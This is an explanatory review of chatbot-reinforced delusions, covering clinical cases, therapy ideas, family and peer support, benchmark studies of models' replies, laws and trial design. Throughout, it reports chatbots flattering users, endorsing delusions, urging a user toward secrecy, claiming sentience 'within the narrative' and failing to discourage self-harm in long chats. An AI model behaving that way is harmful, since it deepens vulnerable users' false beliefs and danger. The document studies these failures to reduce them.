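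Hospital staff gave ChatGPT little attention during his stay. About six months after leaving, he read a newspaper article on chatbots and delusions and contacted the journalist. His psychiatrist then read the full chat log for a second article. Until then the diagnosis had been uncertain, with mania and a short-lived psychotic disorder both possible. The log showed how grandiose his beliefs had been, which settled the diagnosis as mania.

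This student recovered without any training in reasoning. If he had begun a metacognitive course the week after he left hospital, the course would have appeared to cause his recovery. The case supports reading a patient's chat logs, and it also suggests a possible harm from training. Three months after leaving hospital, he was still emotionally fragile and full of self-doubt. Lessons about reasoning errors could make a person in that state feel worse unless the therapist makes clear that everyone makes such errors.

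Munkholm and Østergaard agree with the patient that he would not have become ill without ChatGPT, though they acknowledge that nobody can know this. They are more confident than one case justifies, since mania often first appears in early adulthood anyway.

Ms A's delusions cleared twice, and the student was well at his last follow-up, so clinicians should not tell such patients that their psychosis is irreversible. In the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?*, Columbia University psychiatrist Ragy Girgis does describe psychosis as irreversible once conviction reaches 100 per cent. He partly means that people remain vulnerable to relapse, and Ms A did relapse.

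### An adapted course, step by step

A proposed course for people like these could combine steps taken mostly from existing therapies, especially individual metacognitive training (MCT+).

| Step | Closest existing practice | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about chatbot use | Professional guidance on taking a history | Whether asking improves outcomes |
| Map the spiral from the patient's transcripts | CBT for psychosis, which traces how an event led to a belief | Using chat logs as the record |
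| Practise on neutral chats, then on the patient's own | Metacognitive training and MCT+ | Using chats instead of pictures and stories |
| Test a prediction outside the chat | The Feeling Safe Programme | Grandiose beliefs and beliefs about AI |
| Agree a plan for later use | Relapse-prevention plans | Instructions for the chatbot |

Clinicians need to ask how a patient uses a chatbot as well as for how many hours. Useful questions include what he uses it for, whether he talks to it at night, what it has told him about his belief, and whether it has advised him to keep anything secret. Hudon and Stip's *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions* counts night-time and solitary use among the risks that people may be able to change. Shaddy Saba, co-author of a *JAMA Psychiatry* paper on the subject, compares such questions to asking about alcohol or drugs and recommends a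 similarly non-judgemental tone, according to InsideHook's *Therapists Should Ask Patients About Their AI Use, New Paper Advises*.

In the second step, the patient and therapist read the transcripts in order and mark where each claim first appeared, who introduced it, what evidence supported it and how sure the patient was at the time. For example, the man who suspects his colleagues may remember working out that the manager's friendliness was a cover. But the log shows that the chatbot suggested it on Monday and he repeated it as fact on Tuesday. Ms A's log would also show her own part, since she supplied the idea about her brother and asked for magical realism.

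Whole logs are too long to go through this way. The logs Moore and colleagues studied averaged about 20,600 messages per person, which would take about 57 hours at ten seconds a message. The therapist could concentrate on the first mention of the belief, the points where conviction jumped and the last days before the crisis. Patients should choose what to share and be able to stop if rereading makes the belief feel true again. NICE, which advises the English health service, notes that digital tools may not suit people whose delusions are triggered or worsened by technology, so working from paper may be safer.

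A log also can't show the writer's state of mind. Morrin (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, notes that two people can write similar things in very different states, and that the highest-risk patients sometimes say the least. The therapist therefore has to ask about sleep, mood and events at the time. For safety research, Morrin suggests measuring certainty, openness to counter-evidence, the urge to continue chatting and sleep afterwards. A therapist could also track these from week to week.

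Practice starts with a stranger's conversation, as metacognitive training starts with a stranger's picture. In an invented example, a baker asks a chatbot whether to open a second shop. The patient reads the enthusiastic reply, says how good the plan seems and then sees what the reply left out, such as the rent. In another exercise, the patient compares the chatbot's answers when the baker favoured the plan with its answers when she opposed it. The therapist waits until after these exercises to ask whether anything similar happened in the patient's own chats.

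The next step is to test a prediction whose outcome the chatbot cannot influence. Once out of danger, the Danish student could have agreed on a pass mark with his therapist, then written down each morning for ten trading days whether a share index would rise or fall, without investing any money. If rises and falls are equally likely, a worthless method has about a 5 per cent chance of getting at least eight of ten right, and about a 1 per cent chance of getting at least nine. A pass mark of nine would therefore rule out most lucky runs. It would also usually fail a method that was right 60 per cent of the time, but the student claimed far more than that for his method, which he believed could protect a continent.

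Agreeing on the pass mark first makes a failure harder to explain away. The therapist should also discuss in advance how a failure might feel, especially if the belief has become a source of self-respect. Some beliefs can't be tested this way. The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* reports that Allan Brooks, who works for the Human Line Project, finds the spiritual delusions in its support group harder to disprove than those about mathematics and logic. For Ms A, talking about her brother's death might have been kinder and more useful than testing whether he had left a message.

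### A plan written while well

The course would end with a plan for using chatbots again. The plan would include a fixed stopping time, a person to call, and a rule about telling a clinician when the user is sleeping less, none of which depends on the software. Experts agreed on similar recommendations for young people's online lives before chatbots became common. *Developing good practice indicators to assist mental health practitioners* lists ways to recognise when online activity points to worsening health and to find offline alternatives.

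Hamilton Morrin and his colleagues at King's College London want such plans to extend to the chatbot itself. They published their proposals in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in March 2026, and Rachel Sim reports that they want patients and clinicians to help design the safeguards. *Delusions by design?*, a conference summary by Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), proposes personalised instructions for the assistant, check-ins that prompt the user to reflect, and digital advance statements, in which people record while well how they want others to respond if they become ill.

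*How popular AIs may be fueling psychosis* (Sapatkin, 2025) gives more detail from a preprint of the work. The patient, ideally with a clinician, writes standing instructions for the chatbot. These list early warning signs and themes from past delusions, and allow the chatbot to intervene gently if they return. The instructions can also include a message from the patient to himself, which the chatbot would show him when he seems to be losing touch with reality.

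Ms A's plan might have listed her brother and "digital resurrection" as themes, and short sleep and all-night chats as warning signs. If these appeared, the chatbot would stop discussing whether her brother could return, show her own message and suggest that she call a named friend. This could have helped before her second episode, since both episodes followed lost sleep. But a list of old themes would not have covered her new belief that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. Warning signs such as sleep loss may be more useful than themes, although a chatbot could detect them only from what she tells it and perhaps from the time of her messages.

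The proposal has weaknesses. A patient who is becoming ill can delete the instructions or switch to another chatbot. The instructions also give a company the patient's psychiatric history. Naming old delusions in every conversation might lead the chatbot to raise them, if Koyuturk and colleagues' suspicion about copying is right. And a plan based on past episodes can't help someone who has never had one, such as the Danish student. Morrin and colleagues based their review on published case reports, press accounts and early research, which can suggest such a plan but cannot show that it works. A clinician who tries the plan should also give a copy to a relative.

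### What professional bodies advise

Professional advice so far is mostly to ask about chatbot use, limit it and treat the illness as usual. In June 2026 the American Psychological Association issued a guide for patients that recommends checking a chatbot's advice and capping use so it doesn't crowd out sleep, work or social contact. epocrates' *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026) advises clinicians to watch for dependency and for distorted thinking that a chatbot has reinforced. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Chatbot Risks Take Center Stage at Psych Congress Elevate* reports that speakers at the psychiatric conference recommended documenting chatbot use, educating patients, limiting harmful exposure and giving standard care for the underlying condition.

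*ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations*, in *Psychiatric News*, reports that researchers who tested ChatGPT on psychotic prompts also want clinicians to ask routinely about chatbot use. *Illusions of intelligence, connection and reality* (2025), in *Australasian Psychiatry*, goes further, recommending that risk assessments consider what the chatbot tells the patient. The Danish case supports this, because asking only how often the student used ChatGPT would not have revealed that it was urging secrecy.

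This advice rests on clinical judgement and on evidence that chatbots can respond badly, rather than on trials of the advice itself. Limiting use takes few resources and could plausibly help. Girgis calls it the number one treatment for AI psychosis and thinks that asking the person to spend less time on the chatbot "should be adequate". That is far too confident when the person is manic or acting on a delusion.

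Clinicians may also need training. The American Psychiatric Association's *AI in Psychiatric Practice* (2026) found that 18 per cent of surveyed members felt very informed about AI and 65 per cent felt somewhat informed. Therapists should know that a chatbot can answer the same question differently once the user has revealed which answer they hope for.

### Families

The Danish student reached hospital because his family stepped in, and relatives can often see lost sleep or withdrawal when a clinician can't. Knowing what to say is harder. A wife who agrees that her husband's colleagues are plotting against him gives him more evidence for the belief, but if she argues over every detail, he may defend it harder. A chatbot may also have already told him that other people won't understand.

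The usual advice is to respond to the feeling without endorsing the belief. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* recommends this approach for chatbots, and it applies equally well to people. The wife could tell her husband that the past week sounds frightening, that she sees the meetings differently, and that she would like to help him sleep and find someone to talk to. She would be telling the truth without requiring him to give up the belief first.

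The Human Line Project's support group uses a method called LEAP, which The Hustle spells out as learn, empathise, agree, partner. "Agree" means finding something both people accept, such as that the person with the delusion is exhausted, and "partner" means working on that together. This gives the person a reason to see a doctor without having to admit to a delusion.

Relatives can also ask the person to use the chatbot less, starting at night. Taking a phone away by force could confirm a suspicion of persecution or cut off the person's main source of company, so negotiating a limit and offering something to replace the chatbot is better. Talk of suicide or violence, or several nights with almost no sleep, calls for urgent medical help instead. NHS England's *Mental health personalised care framework* says services should involve families in planning how to prevent harm, so relatives can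 reasonably ask to take part.

### Peer groups

The best-known peer group began as a small chat on Reddit. In January 2026 it had around 200 members, and its moderators included people who had been through spirals, according to Michigan Public (2026). The Hustle later reported about 400 members, with some 20 people at each weekly meeting. The group now vets newcomers because AI enthusiasts disrupted early meetings. The National's *AI users are reporting spirals into paranoia, delusion and psychosis* (2025) reports that the Human Line Project, which runs the group, also connects people with clinicians and lawyers.

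One of the moderators, James, recognised his own delusion while reading a newspaper story about Brooks. He told Peoria Public Radio (2026) that he thought, "This is what happened to me." He saw the error in someone else's story before he saw it in his own, which is how metacognitive training is supposed to work. Former users may be especially good at helping others do this because they can describe a spiral from experience without talking down to anyone. Participants need examples similar enough to their own experience to recognise, so a group could collect short accounts of scientific, spiritual and persecutory spirals.

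There is little evidence that the group helps people. Its moderators told Futurism that it had helped several users avoid an imminent breakdown, but nobody has published how many others left, got worse or would have recovered anyway. The group does not claim to provide therapy. Its links with lawyers may attract people who have already decided that the chatbot was to blame, and members could overlook other causes that need treatment, such as mania.

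The nearest research concerns online groups for people who hear voices. *It Was Like a Little Family* (Sears, 2026) reports a British study in which such groups helped members feel less isolated, relate better to their voices and imagine a more hopeful future. Feeling less isolated would help many chatbot users too. But hearing-voices groups generally accept whatever explanation a member gives for the voices, and a group that did the same with an AI-associated delusion could reinforce it, as the chatbot did. Peer groups therefore need a moderator who will question beliefs kindly and a clinician to call when a member is in danger.

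### Who reaches a clinician

Many people with false beliefs that a chatbot has reinforced never see a clinician, or see one only in a crisis. About three months passed between the student uploading his diary and entering hospital, during which his family, his friends and the politicians he contacted had more chance to notice a problem than any psychiatrist. Most of the Vanderbilt patients were also already in a first episode.

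Contact with services is not enough if clinicians don't ask patients about chatbot use. Researchers led by Østergaard found only 181 notes mentioning chatbots in the records of about 54,000 Danish patients, Futurism reports, so at most about one patient in 300 had such a note. Speakers at a conference covered by HMP Global Learning Network said 48.7 per cent of American adults with mental health conditions had used language models for support. Pierre and colleagues describe what appears to be the same survey as covering only people who already used chatbots, so the true share is probably lower, though unlikely to be as low as one in 300.

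In an American Psychological Association survey, more than three-quarters of psychologists said they had patients who discussed using AI for mental health, and 15 per cent said they had patients who were developing distorted thinking or delusions. But only 6.3 per cent of the psychologists invited completed the survey, and those who had seen a problem may have been more willing to respond.

In a UCSF article (2026), Karthik Sarma, one of the psychiatrists who reported Ms A's case, advises people to tell their doctor what they discuss with AI. Someone who believes that a chatbot has trusted him with a secret probably won't, so a clinician-led course is more likely to prevent a second episode than a first. Ms A had an outpatient psychiatrist after her first hospital stay, and the months when she was talking at length to "Alfred" would have been a good time to start such a course.

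## Delivery by the assistant itself

Clinicians usually meet a chatbot user after a crisis, whereas the chatbot is in use from the user's first unusual question. It could stop reinforcing false beliefs, prompt the user to test them, or teach the user about thinking habits as a metacognitive trainer does. Success at one of these tasks doesn't imply success at another. A chatbot may stop reinforcing a delusion without teaching the user to doubt it, or explain jumping to conclusions well and still reinforce the delusion later.

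### Whether newer chatbots still reinforce delusions

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 589 excerpts, mostly of about 20 messages, from the chat logs of 18 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. For each message from the user, the model under test received the real conversation up to that point and wrote one reply, which another model checked for behaviours such as endorsing a delusion. Every test used the original transcript, so a good reply could not change what the user wrote next.

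GPT-5.4, which newer OpenAI models have since followed, showed delusional behaviours in 15.6 per cent of its replies, compared with 86.2 per cent in the original transcripts. This comparison exaggerates the improvement, because the researchers had picked excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly. When they ran GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, on the same excerpts, its rate was 50.3 per cent. Compared with that rate, the improvement is 35 percentage points instead of 71, which is still large. GPT-4o may have behaved worse in actual use than in the rerun, which lacked ChatGPT's memory and hidden instructions.

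The rate varied widely among other companies' models. It was about 13 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that rarely discouraged harm, 64 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70 per cent for a version of Grok 4.20. Newer models were not always better, since GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4o, scored 32 per cent. Giving GPT-5.4 more time to reason lowered its rate by 2.6 points, which was not statistically significant. In its reasoning, a larger Qwen model treated a user's talk of a sentient AI as a story, which allowed it to claim to be alive "within the narrative".

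Longer histories made most of these problems worse. Each additional 100 messages raised delusional behaviours by about 4 points. After a user had mentioned suicidal thoughts, 30.0 per cent of replies failed to discourage self-harm, and 350 more messages raised that share to 41.1 per cent. Heavy users often have far longer histories, so tests on short excerpts probably understate the risk to them.

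A chatbot also has to notice a slow decline, in which no single message looks alarming. Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, sent the same 30 messages, one a day, to 15 models in late 2025. The invented sender starts with stress at work and a question about online privacy. By the tenth day he is asking whether someone is using technology to alter his thoughts. Four psychology students rated when each model began to treat the messages as possible signs of illness. These are five of the 15:

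| Model | First clinical interpretation | First advice to step away from the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Day 3 | Day 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Day 5 | Day 7 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Day 7 | Never |
| GPT-4o | Day 22 | Day 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never | Never |

Earlier intervention is not always better. By day 3 the man had only slept badly and wondered whether companies could track him through his devices. Sterna and colleagues call Haiku's response premature because it advised him to leave before there had been any chance to reassure him or help him test the idea. Each model had only one conversation, and the script did not change in response to the replies, so the exact day a model intervened matters less than whether it did so within a few days or never.

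Companies report progress on their own tests. In October 2025, OpenAI said that clinicians had found 39 per cent fewer undesirable replies from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations. For users with signs of psychosis or mania, the updated model followed OpenAI's rules in 92 per cent of automated tests, up from 27 per cent for the previous GPT-5, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*. But OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built such tests around cases its existing models handled badly, so they will favour a newer model, as the DelusionEval excerpts do.

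Newer safety reports look more at whole conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which danger becomes clear only from the wider context, and a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor on these tests. However, the tests cover self-harm and violence, and a user who is happy in the false belief that they have disproved established physics may show no sign of either.

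Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* describes having Claude continue real conversations about suicide and self-harm that older models had sometimes handled less well. This is hard because a model tends to stay consistent with replies it treats as its own, which fits Mehta and colleagues' finding that a chatbot's earlier output strongly predicts its later output. Some safeguards are also part of the product rather than the model. In its report on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic says responses to suicide and self-harm had got worse in some ways, and that new instructions on claude.ai largely fixed this. Another company's app using the same model might not include those instructions.

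Results can depend on how researchers access the model. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), research assistants held 20-turn conversations in the ChatGPT app and repeated them through the API, the connection that developers and most researchers use. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the app, while GPT-5 was somewhat worse in the app. When the team retested one API model two months later, its behaviour had reversed. In the app, GPT-5 showed about a third as much harmful behaviour as GPT-4o, so ordinary users did see an improvement, but GPT-5 still rarely pushed back.

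### Changing what the model does before it replies

A developer can also add a step before each reply. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) based 30 fictional users on 40 reported cases. These users believed that an AI was sentient, depended on one emotionally or thought they had a spiritual mission. A language model played each user for 16 turns, moving from casual talk to thoughts of self-harm or harming others. In matched conversations, the same user had the same distress but no delusion. The study covers 4,200 conversations with six models.

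With no added step, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5 per cent of turns. The other four models, whose weights anyone can download, did so in 41 to 61 per cent. These models could usually identify the user's distress when asked, but a delusion often stopped them from acting on it. One of them, OLMo-3-7B, directed users to help in 37 per cent of the most dangerous turns without a delusion, but in only 8 per cent of those with one.

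Aquilina and colleagues tried seven added steps on these four models and compared each with a plain baseline:

| Step before each reply | Confirming the delusion | Odds of directing the user to help, relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the user's distress | No significant change | 1.88 |
| Rate distress, then write guidance for the reply | No significant change | 1.71 |
| Judge whether the user has a delusion | No significant change | No significant change |
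| Judge this, then write guidance for the reply | Significant fall | 1.91 |
| Write guidance only | No significant change | No significant change |
| Summarise the conversation | Tended to rise | 0.61 |
| Follow fixed safety instructions | No significant change | 1.71 |

In conversations without a delusion, rating distress multiplied the odds that a reply would enable harm by 0.36. When a delusion was present, that effect was multiplied by 2.69, which gives about 0.97, so rating distress had almost no benefit. To stop confirming delusions, the models needed both a judgement that a delusion was present and guidance on how to respond. Summaries may have done harm because they repeated the delusion just before the model replied.

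These results come from fairly small models, since GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had little room for improvement. They matter most for companion apps built on downloadable models. Even there, the most effective step depends on the model recognising delusional turns, and OLMo-3-7B missed 80 per cent of them.

Safer replies can still be warm. Psychiatrists try to acknowledge a patient's distress without agreeing with the delusion, which Aquilina and colleagues call non-collusive empathy. In delusional conversations, 73 to 81 per cent of the downloadable models' emotionally validating replies also confirmed the delusion or enabled harm. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were about equally safe, but Haiku was more dismissive of the user's emotions, scoring 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.38 for GPT-5.5. Human raters agreed poorly on dismissiveness, so the size of that gap is uncertain.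 Sterna and colleagues similarly found that Claude Opus 4.5 offered much more emotional support than Haiku, yet advised the man to step away from the chatbot on 23 of the 30 days.

In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) gave the chatbot a score for delusion-related language in the conversation. They built simulated users from the posts of 1,166 people on Reddit forums about paranoia, hearing voices and feeling unreal, and used a classifier to score each message from 0 to 1. Over 34 turns with GPT-5, the score rose by an average of 0.021 per turn, but when GPT-5 saw the score before replying, it fell by 0.019 per turn. Two other models showed the same reversal.

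The reversal is less impressive than it looks. The researchers trained the classifier to tell posts on those forums from posts on forums about subjects such as engineering and cooking, so a chatbot could lower the score by changing the subject. In addition, people who feel unreal often know that something is wrong with their perception, so they are a poor stand-in for people with delusions.

A third approach corrects a bad reply before it can influence later ones. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, simulated 810 conversations between nine chatbots and users with various psychiatric vulnerabilities. Replies were most worrying when the user was prone to psychosis or mania, and they got worse as conversations went on. The researchers found the first seriously worrying reply in a conversation, replaced it with a calmer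 one and let the chat continue. The chatbot's next five replies were about 0.4 points less worrying on a ten-point scale than those in an unchanged copy of the conversation, and the benefit did not clearly fade over those turns.

The effect is small, but the simulated users were trying to provoke bad replies. The intervention also supports Mehta and colleagues' account, because changing one of the chatbot's own messages changed the later ones. A company could have a second model check replies and rewrite the worst before the user sees them, though it would sometimes flag replies that were fine.

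All three studies used language models to simulate users. The studies are good evidence about how chatbots reply, but a simulated user has no job, family or pride to lose by giving up a belief. None of them shows that a real person would become less convinced.

### Prompts, breaks and crisis referral

Hudon and Stip, in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions*, want chatbots to do some of what a therapist does in CBT for psychosis. A chatbot would present uncertainty as normal, invite several explanations, and suggest contact with other people when it detects distress or a growing conviction. They call some of these prompts "reality-testing nudges". They also propose group metacognitive training as one way to prepare vulnerable people to live with such technology. Their article is a viewpoint and does not test any of these proposals.

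If the man who is suspicious of his colleagues mentioned a closed door, a chatbot could ask what else might explain it and what he would expect to see next week if that explanation were right. He could then check the explanation against what happens at the office instead of relying on the chatbot for an answer.

A careless version could make things worse. Shimgekar and colleagues noticed that when simulated users feared surveillance, chatbots often offered to "think through why this might be happening", and the users' delusional language increased. Their study can't show that those phrases caused the increase, but a chatbot that lists possible explanations for a fear gives the user more material for it. A better prompt would ask the user for one observation from outside the chat and then drop the subject.

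OpenAI has also added break reminders to long sessions, widened access to crisis hotlines, and begun moving sensitive conversations to safer models. The percentages it published with these changes measure the model's replies, not how many people took a break or called a hotline.

A chatbot can refer users to help and still reinforce their false beliefs. In the ChatGPT app, Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred users to outside help about equally often, although GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour. In Sterna and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-V3 mentioned professional help on day 3 but not again as the man got worse. The number of referrals is therefore a poor measure of safety, though a referral is still worth making because a person in danger may act on it.

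Laws have focused on the same measures. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. Operators must tell users the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled. They must have a published procedure for handling suicidal thoughts and self-harm, including referral to crisis services. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue, and from July 2027 operators must report their crisis referrals to the state each year.

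New York's law, in force since November 2025, also requires a procedure for suicidal thoughts, and it requires a notice every three hours that the chatbot is not human for adults as well. Neither law was written to address delusions, and their requirements would do little about most spirals. Many conversations in the original chat logs were short and would probably have ended before the first reminder. The notice also closely resembles the plain banner that had no detectable effect in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment. It may do even less for someone who knows the chatbot is an AI but believes it is conscious.

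Moore and colleagues report that officials from 42 US states demanded that AI companies guard against sycophancy and "delusional outputs". This demand is not a legal standard, which would need an agreed way to measure such outputs.

### Whether a chatbot can lower a false belief

The strongest evidence that a chatbot can weaken real people's false beliefs concerns conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Some then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which was instructed to answer that evidence and reduce their belief. The others discussed an unrelated subject with it. Among those who discussed their theory, belief in it fell by about 20 per cent on average, equivalent to going from 80 per cent sure to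 64 per cent sure. The reduction lasted at least two months and also occurred in people with deeply held beliefs.

In later experiments, Costello and colleagues found that the model's ability to lower belief in conspiracy theories depended on its use of facts and evidence. Boissin and colleagues (2025) found the same effect when participants thought they were talking to a person, so it does not depend on special trust in machines. But in 2026 Costello's group reported that GPT-4o could raise belief in a conspiracy theory about as effectively as it could lower it. Whether a chatbot weakens or strengthens a false belief therefore depends on which side it argues, and in a spiral it argues for the belief.

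In these conversations, unlike in a delusional spiral, the chatbot was new to the participant and had never endorsed the theory, and it could draw on a public record. No public record exists of what the suspicious man's colleagues discuss behind a closed door. If he asked a chatbot for the facts, it could offer only general reasons for doubt, which did little in Costello's experiments.

Grandiose beliefs about science may respond better, because a capable model can check the mathematics. Allan Brooks of the Human Line Project once spent weeks convinced that he and ChatGPT had made a mathematical breakthrough. The New York Times reported in August 2025 that he then described the idea to Google's Gemini, and that Gemini's reply that it was almost certainly false helped end the delusion. Brooks already had doubts when he asked, but the case still shows that a chatbot with no history of agreeing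 with the user can help. It is also a real example of the exercise of taking an idea to a fresh session.

A person can change one belief without learning to test beliefs. Unaided accuracy declined in the four-week study described earlier, so a course would have to build skills that people can use without the chatbot.

Trials of therapy chatbots give little guidance on psychosis. Aquilina and colleagues cite early programs such as Woebot and Tess, which reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety in the short term but rarely did better than an active comparison. They also cite a review of 160 studies of mental health chatbots, only a small minority of which tested whether the chatbot works. A therapist's warmth and encouragement are fairly safe when a patient is sad, but the same encouragement can strengthen a delusional patient's belief.

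A cautious course would therefore leave as little as possible for the chatbot to invent. It would use a fixed set of puzzles, as group metacognitive training does, so the evidence in them would not depend on the user's opinions. It would run in a separate session without access to earlier chats. The chatbot could explain a puzzle again or answer questions about it, but users would discuss their own beliefs with a person. The law may also limit such a course. Illinois has barred companies from offering AI therapy since August 2025. Help with a particular person's delusion would probably count as therapy, although general lessons on thinking habits might count as education.

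### Objections to relying on the chatbot

For some users, the chatbot is part of the delusion. Ms A thought that ChatGPT was testing her, so a quiz from ChatGPT might have confirmed that belief. A chatbot's denial that it is conscious also doesn't help much if the user thinks its makers force it to say so. Sterna and colleagues criticise GPT-5.1 for identifying the man's delusion but remaining his companion, which may have undermined its message. With these users, the chatbot should probably say little about itself and direct them to someone they know, or show them a message from a plan they wrote with a clinician.

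Users who dislike being challenged can also switch to another chatbot. In DelusionEval the rate of delusional behaviour ranged from 11 per cent for the best GPT model to 70 per cent for Grok, so an agreeable alternative is easy to find, and no company can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. This is a good reason to challenge users gently and to apply the same rules to every company. It is a weaker reason to keep agreeing, because a chatbot that retains a user by endorsing a delusion does not protect that user. Switching can also help, as it did for Brooks.

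Safeguards can weaken in long conversations, and this problem is harder to address. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 intervened more often when a delusion was present, but those conversations had only 16 turns. A second model that has not taken part in the conversation could check the replies. It would need a short record of how the user's certainty and sleep had changed, because the latest messages alone would not reveal a decline like the one in Sterna and colleagues' script. The chatbot that writes the replies should not see this record, because summaries made replies worse in Aquilina and colleagues' test.

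Finally, companies earn money when people use their chatbots. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* describes intense pressure on OpenAI to grow and to turn users into paying customers. Since sycophantic replies make people more willing to return, a company that measures success by return visits has a reason to keep some flattery. This pressure is not decisive, since OpenAI did make GPT-5 less sycophantic than GPT-4o, at a time of lawsuits and bad publicity. But a company can change a chatbot for better or worse without notice, so outside researchers would need to test the product people use and retest it after each update.

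## How to test these interventions ethically

No registered trial appears to target beliefs that a chatbot has reinforced. Researchers designing one could learn most from the people who are easiest to harm. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (1964, last amended October 2024), a code for medical research, lets researchers include especially vulnerable people only if they cannot do the study in a less vulnerable group, or if excluding them would worsen existing disparities. Testing should therefore start with software and old transcripts, and reach patients last.

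### Five stages

| Stage | What it can show | What would justify the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | How a chatbot replies to many kinds of user | Replies to vulnerable users improve, replies to healthy users get no worse, and clinicians agree with the automatic ratings |
| Replayed transcripts | How it replies to what real people wrote | The improvement holds with long histories and for each person's transcripts, not only on average |
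| Volunteers with harmless false beliefs | Whether an exercise changes what people think | Unjustified confidence falls, justified confidence does not, and the difference is still there a week later |
| Delusion-prone users | Whether conviction and distress fall in ordinary life | Conviction falls without more distress or more serious adverse events |
| Patients under care | Whether a course adds anything to treatment | A benefit here would justify a larger trial in ordinary clinics |

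Simulated users cannot learn anything lasting, so the first two stages can test changes to a chatbot or the standing instructions a patient writes for it, but lessons can be tested only from the third stage on.

Weilnhammer and colleagues combined five psychological vulnerabilities with six aims, such as seeking permission for something risky, to create 30 simulated users. They also simulated healthy users, which is useful because a safeguard that treats everyone as ill would look good in a test that included only ill users. Twenty-seven clinicians gave 488 ratings of exchanges from these conversations. An automatic rater's scores correlated with a clinician's at 0.49, while two clinicians' scores correlated at 0.41. This agreement is good enough for comparing averages over hundreds of conversations, but too poor for judging a single reply. Chandra's mathematical model of a user, from *Sycophantic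 Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), could serve as a check even before these simulations.

Replayed transcripts are more realistic, but researchers have few of them. DelusionEval draws on 18 people. Even if a new model replied perfectly to all 18, and they were a random sample of such users, it could still fail with up to about 15 per cent of similar people, because a model with that failure rate would have roughly a 5 per cent chance of passing all 18 (0.85^18 ≈ 0.05). The histories also need to be long. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) warn in *"AI Psychosis" in Context* that short tests can underestimate the danger of some chatbots and miss improvements in others that appear only with more context. But Moore and colleagues could not reliably anonymise longer histories and did not release them, so outside teams may have to send their models to whoever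 holds the data.

Raters will also need a rule for mixed replies. One rater who worked with Kirgis and colleagues noted that GPT-5 consistently challenged a user's false claims but often began with a short statement that seemed to validate them.

In the third stage, volunteers could solve a puzzle like the hidden number rule that Batista and Griffiths used, where a false belief has no consequences and one sentence corrects it. Three groups would be enough. The first would do the exercise and then use a sycophantic chatbot, the second would use the same chatbot after an unrelated lesson, and the third would use a neutral chatbot after that same lesson. Comparing the second and third groups would show how much harm the sycophancy does, and researchers could then calculate what share of that harm the exercise prevents. The banner experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues did not allow this calculation.

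Researchers could find delusion-prone users with a screening questionnaire. In *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux surveyed young adults and found that those at elevated risk of psychosis were more likely to treat a chatbot as a friend, therapist or romantic partner. Those at elevated risk also reported delusion-like experiences with chatbots much more often. Because the survey took place at a single point in time, it cannot show whether the risk or the chatbot use came first. It does suggest that the people researchers would need for a trial are already using chatbots in these ways.

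Patients come last partly because they are hard to find. The Vanderbilt team identified 28 cases over about three years and four months, or roughly eight a year. At that rate, recruiting 350 patients for a trial would take one such centre more than 40 years, or 20 centres about two years, even if every patient agreed to take part. Clinicians would find more cases if they routinely asked about chatbot use.

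### How many people a trial needs

Researchers usually accept a 5 per cent risk of a false positive and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, which they call 80 per cent power. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where d is the effect size, 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk and 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. Many people round 15.7 up to 16.

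| Effect size | People per group | Why this size matters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 33 | The highest published average for metacognitive training on delusions |
| 0.30 | 175 | The middle of the likelier range, 0.2 to 0.4 |
| 0.15 | 698 | The smallest effect the banner experiment was built to detect |

Halving the effect size quadruples the number of people a trial needs. A team that planned for an effect of 0.69 and recruited 33 people per group would have less than a one in four chance of detecting an effect of 0.30.

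Rare outcomes need far more. Suppose again that one heavy user in 1,000 would develop a delusion, and that a course halves this risk. With p₁ = 0.001 and p₂ = 0.0005,

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² ≈ 47,000 per group

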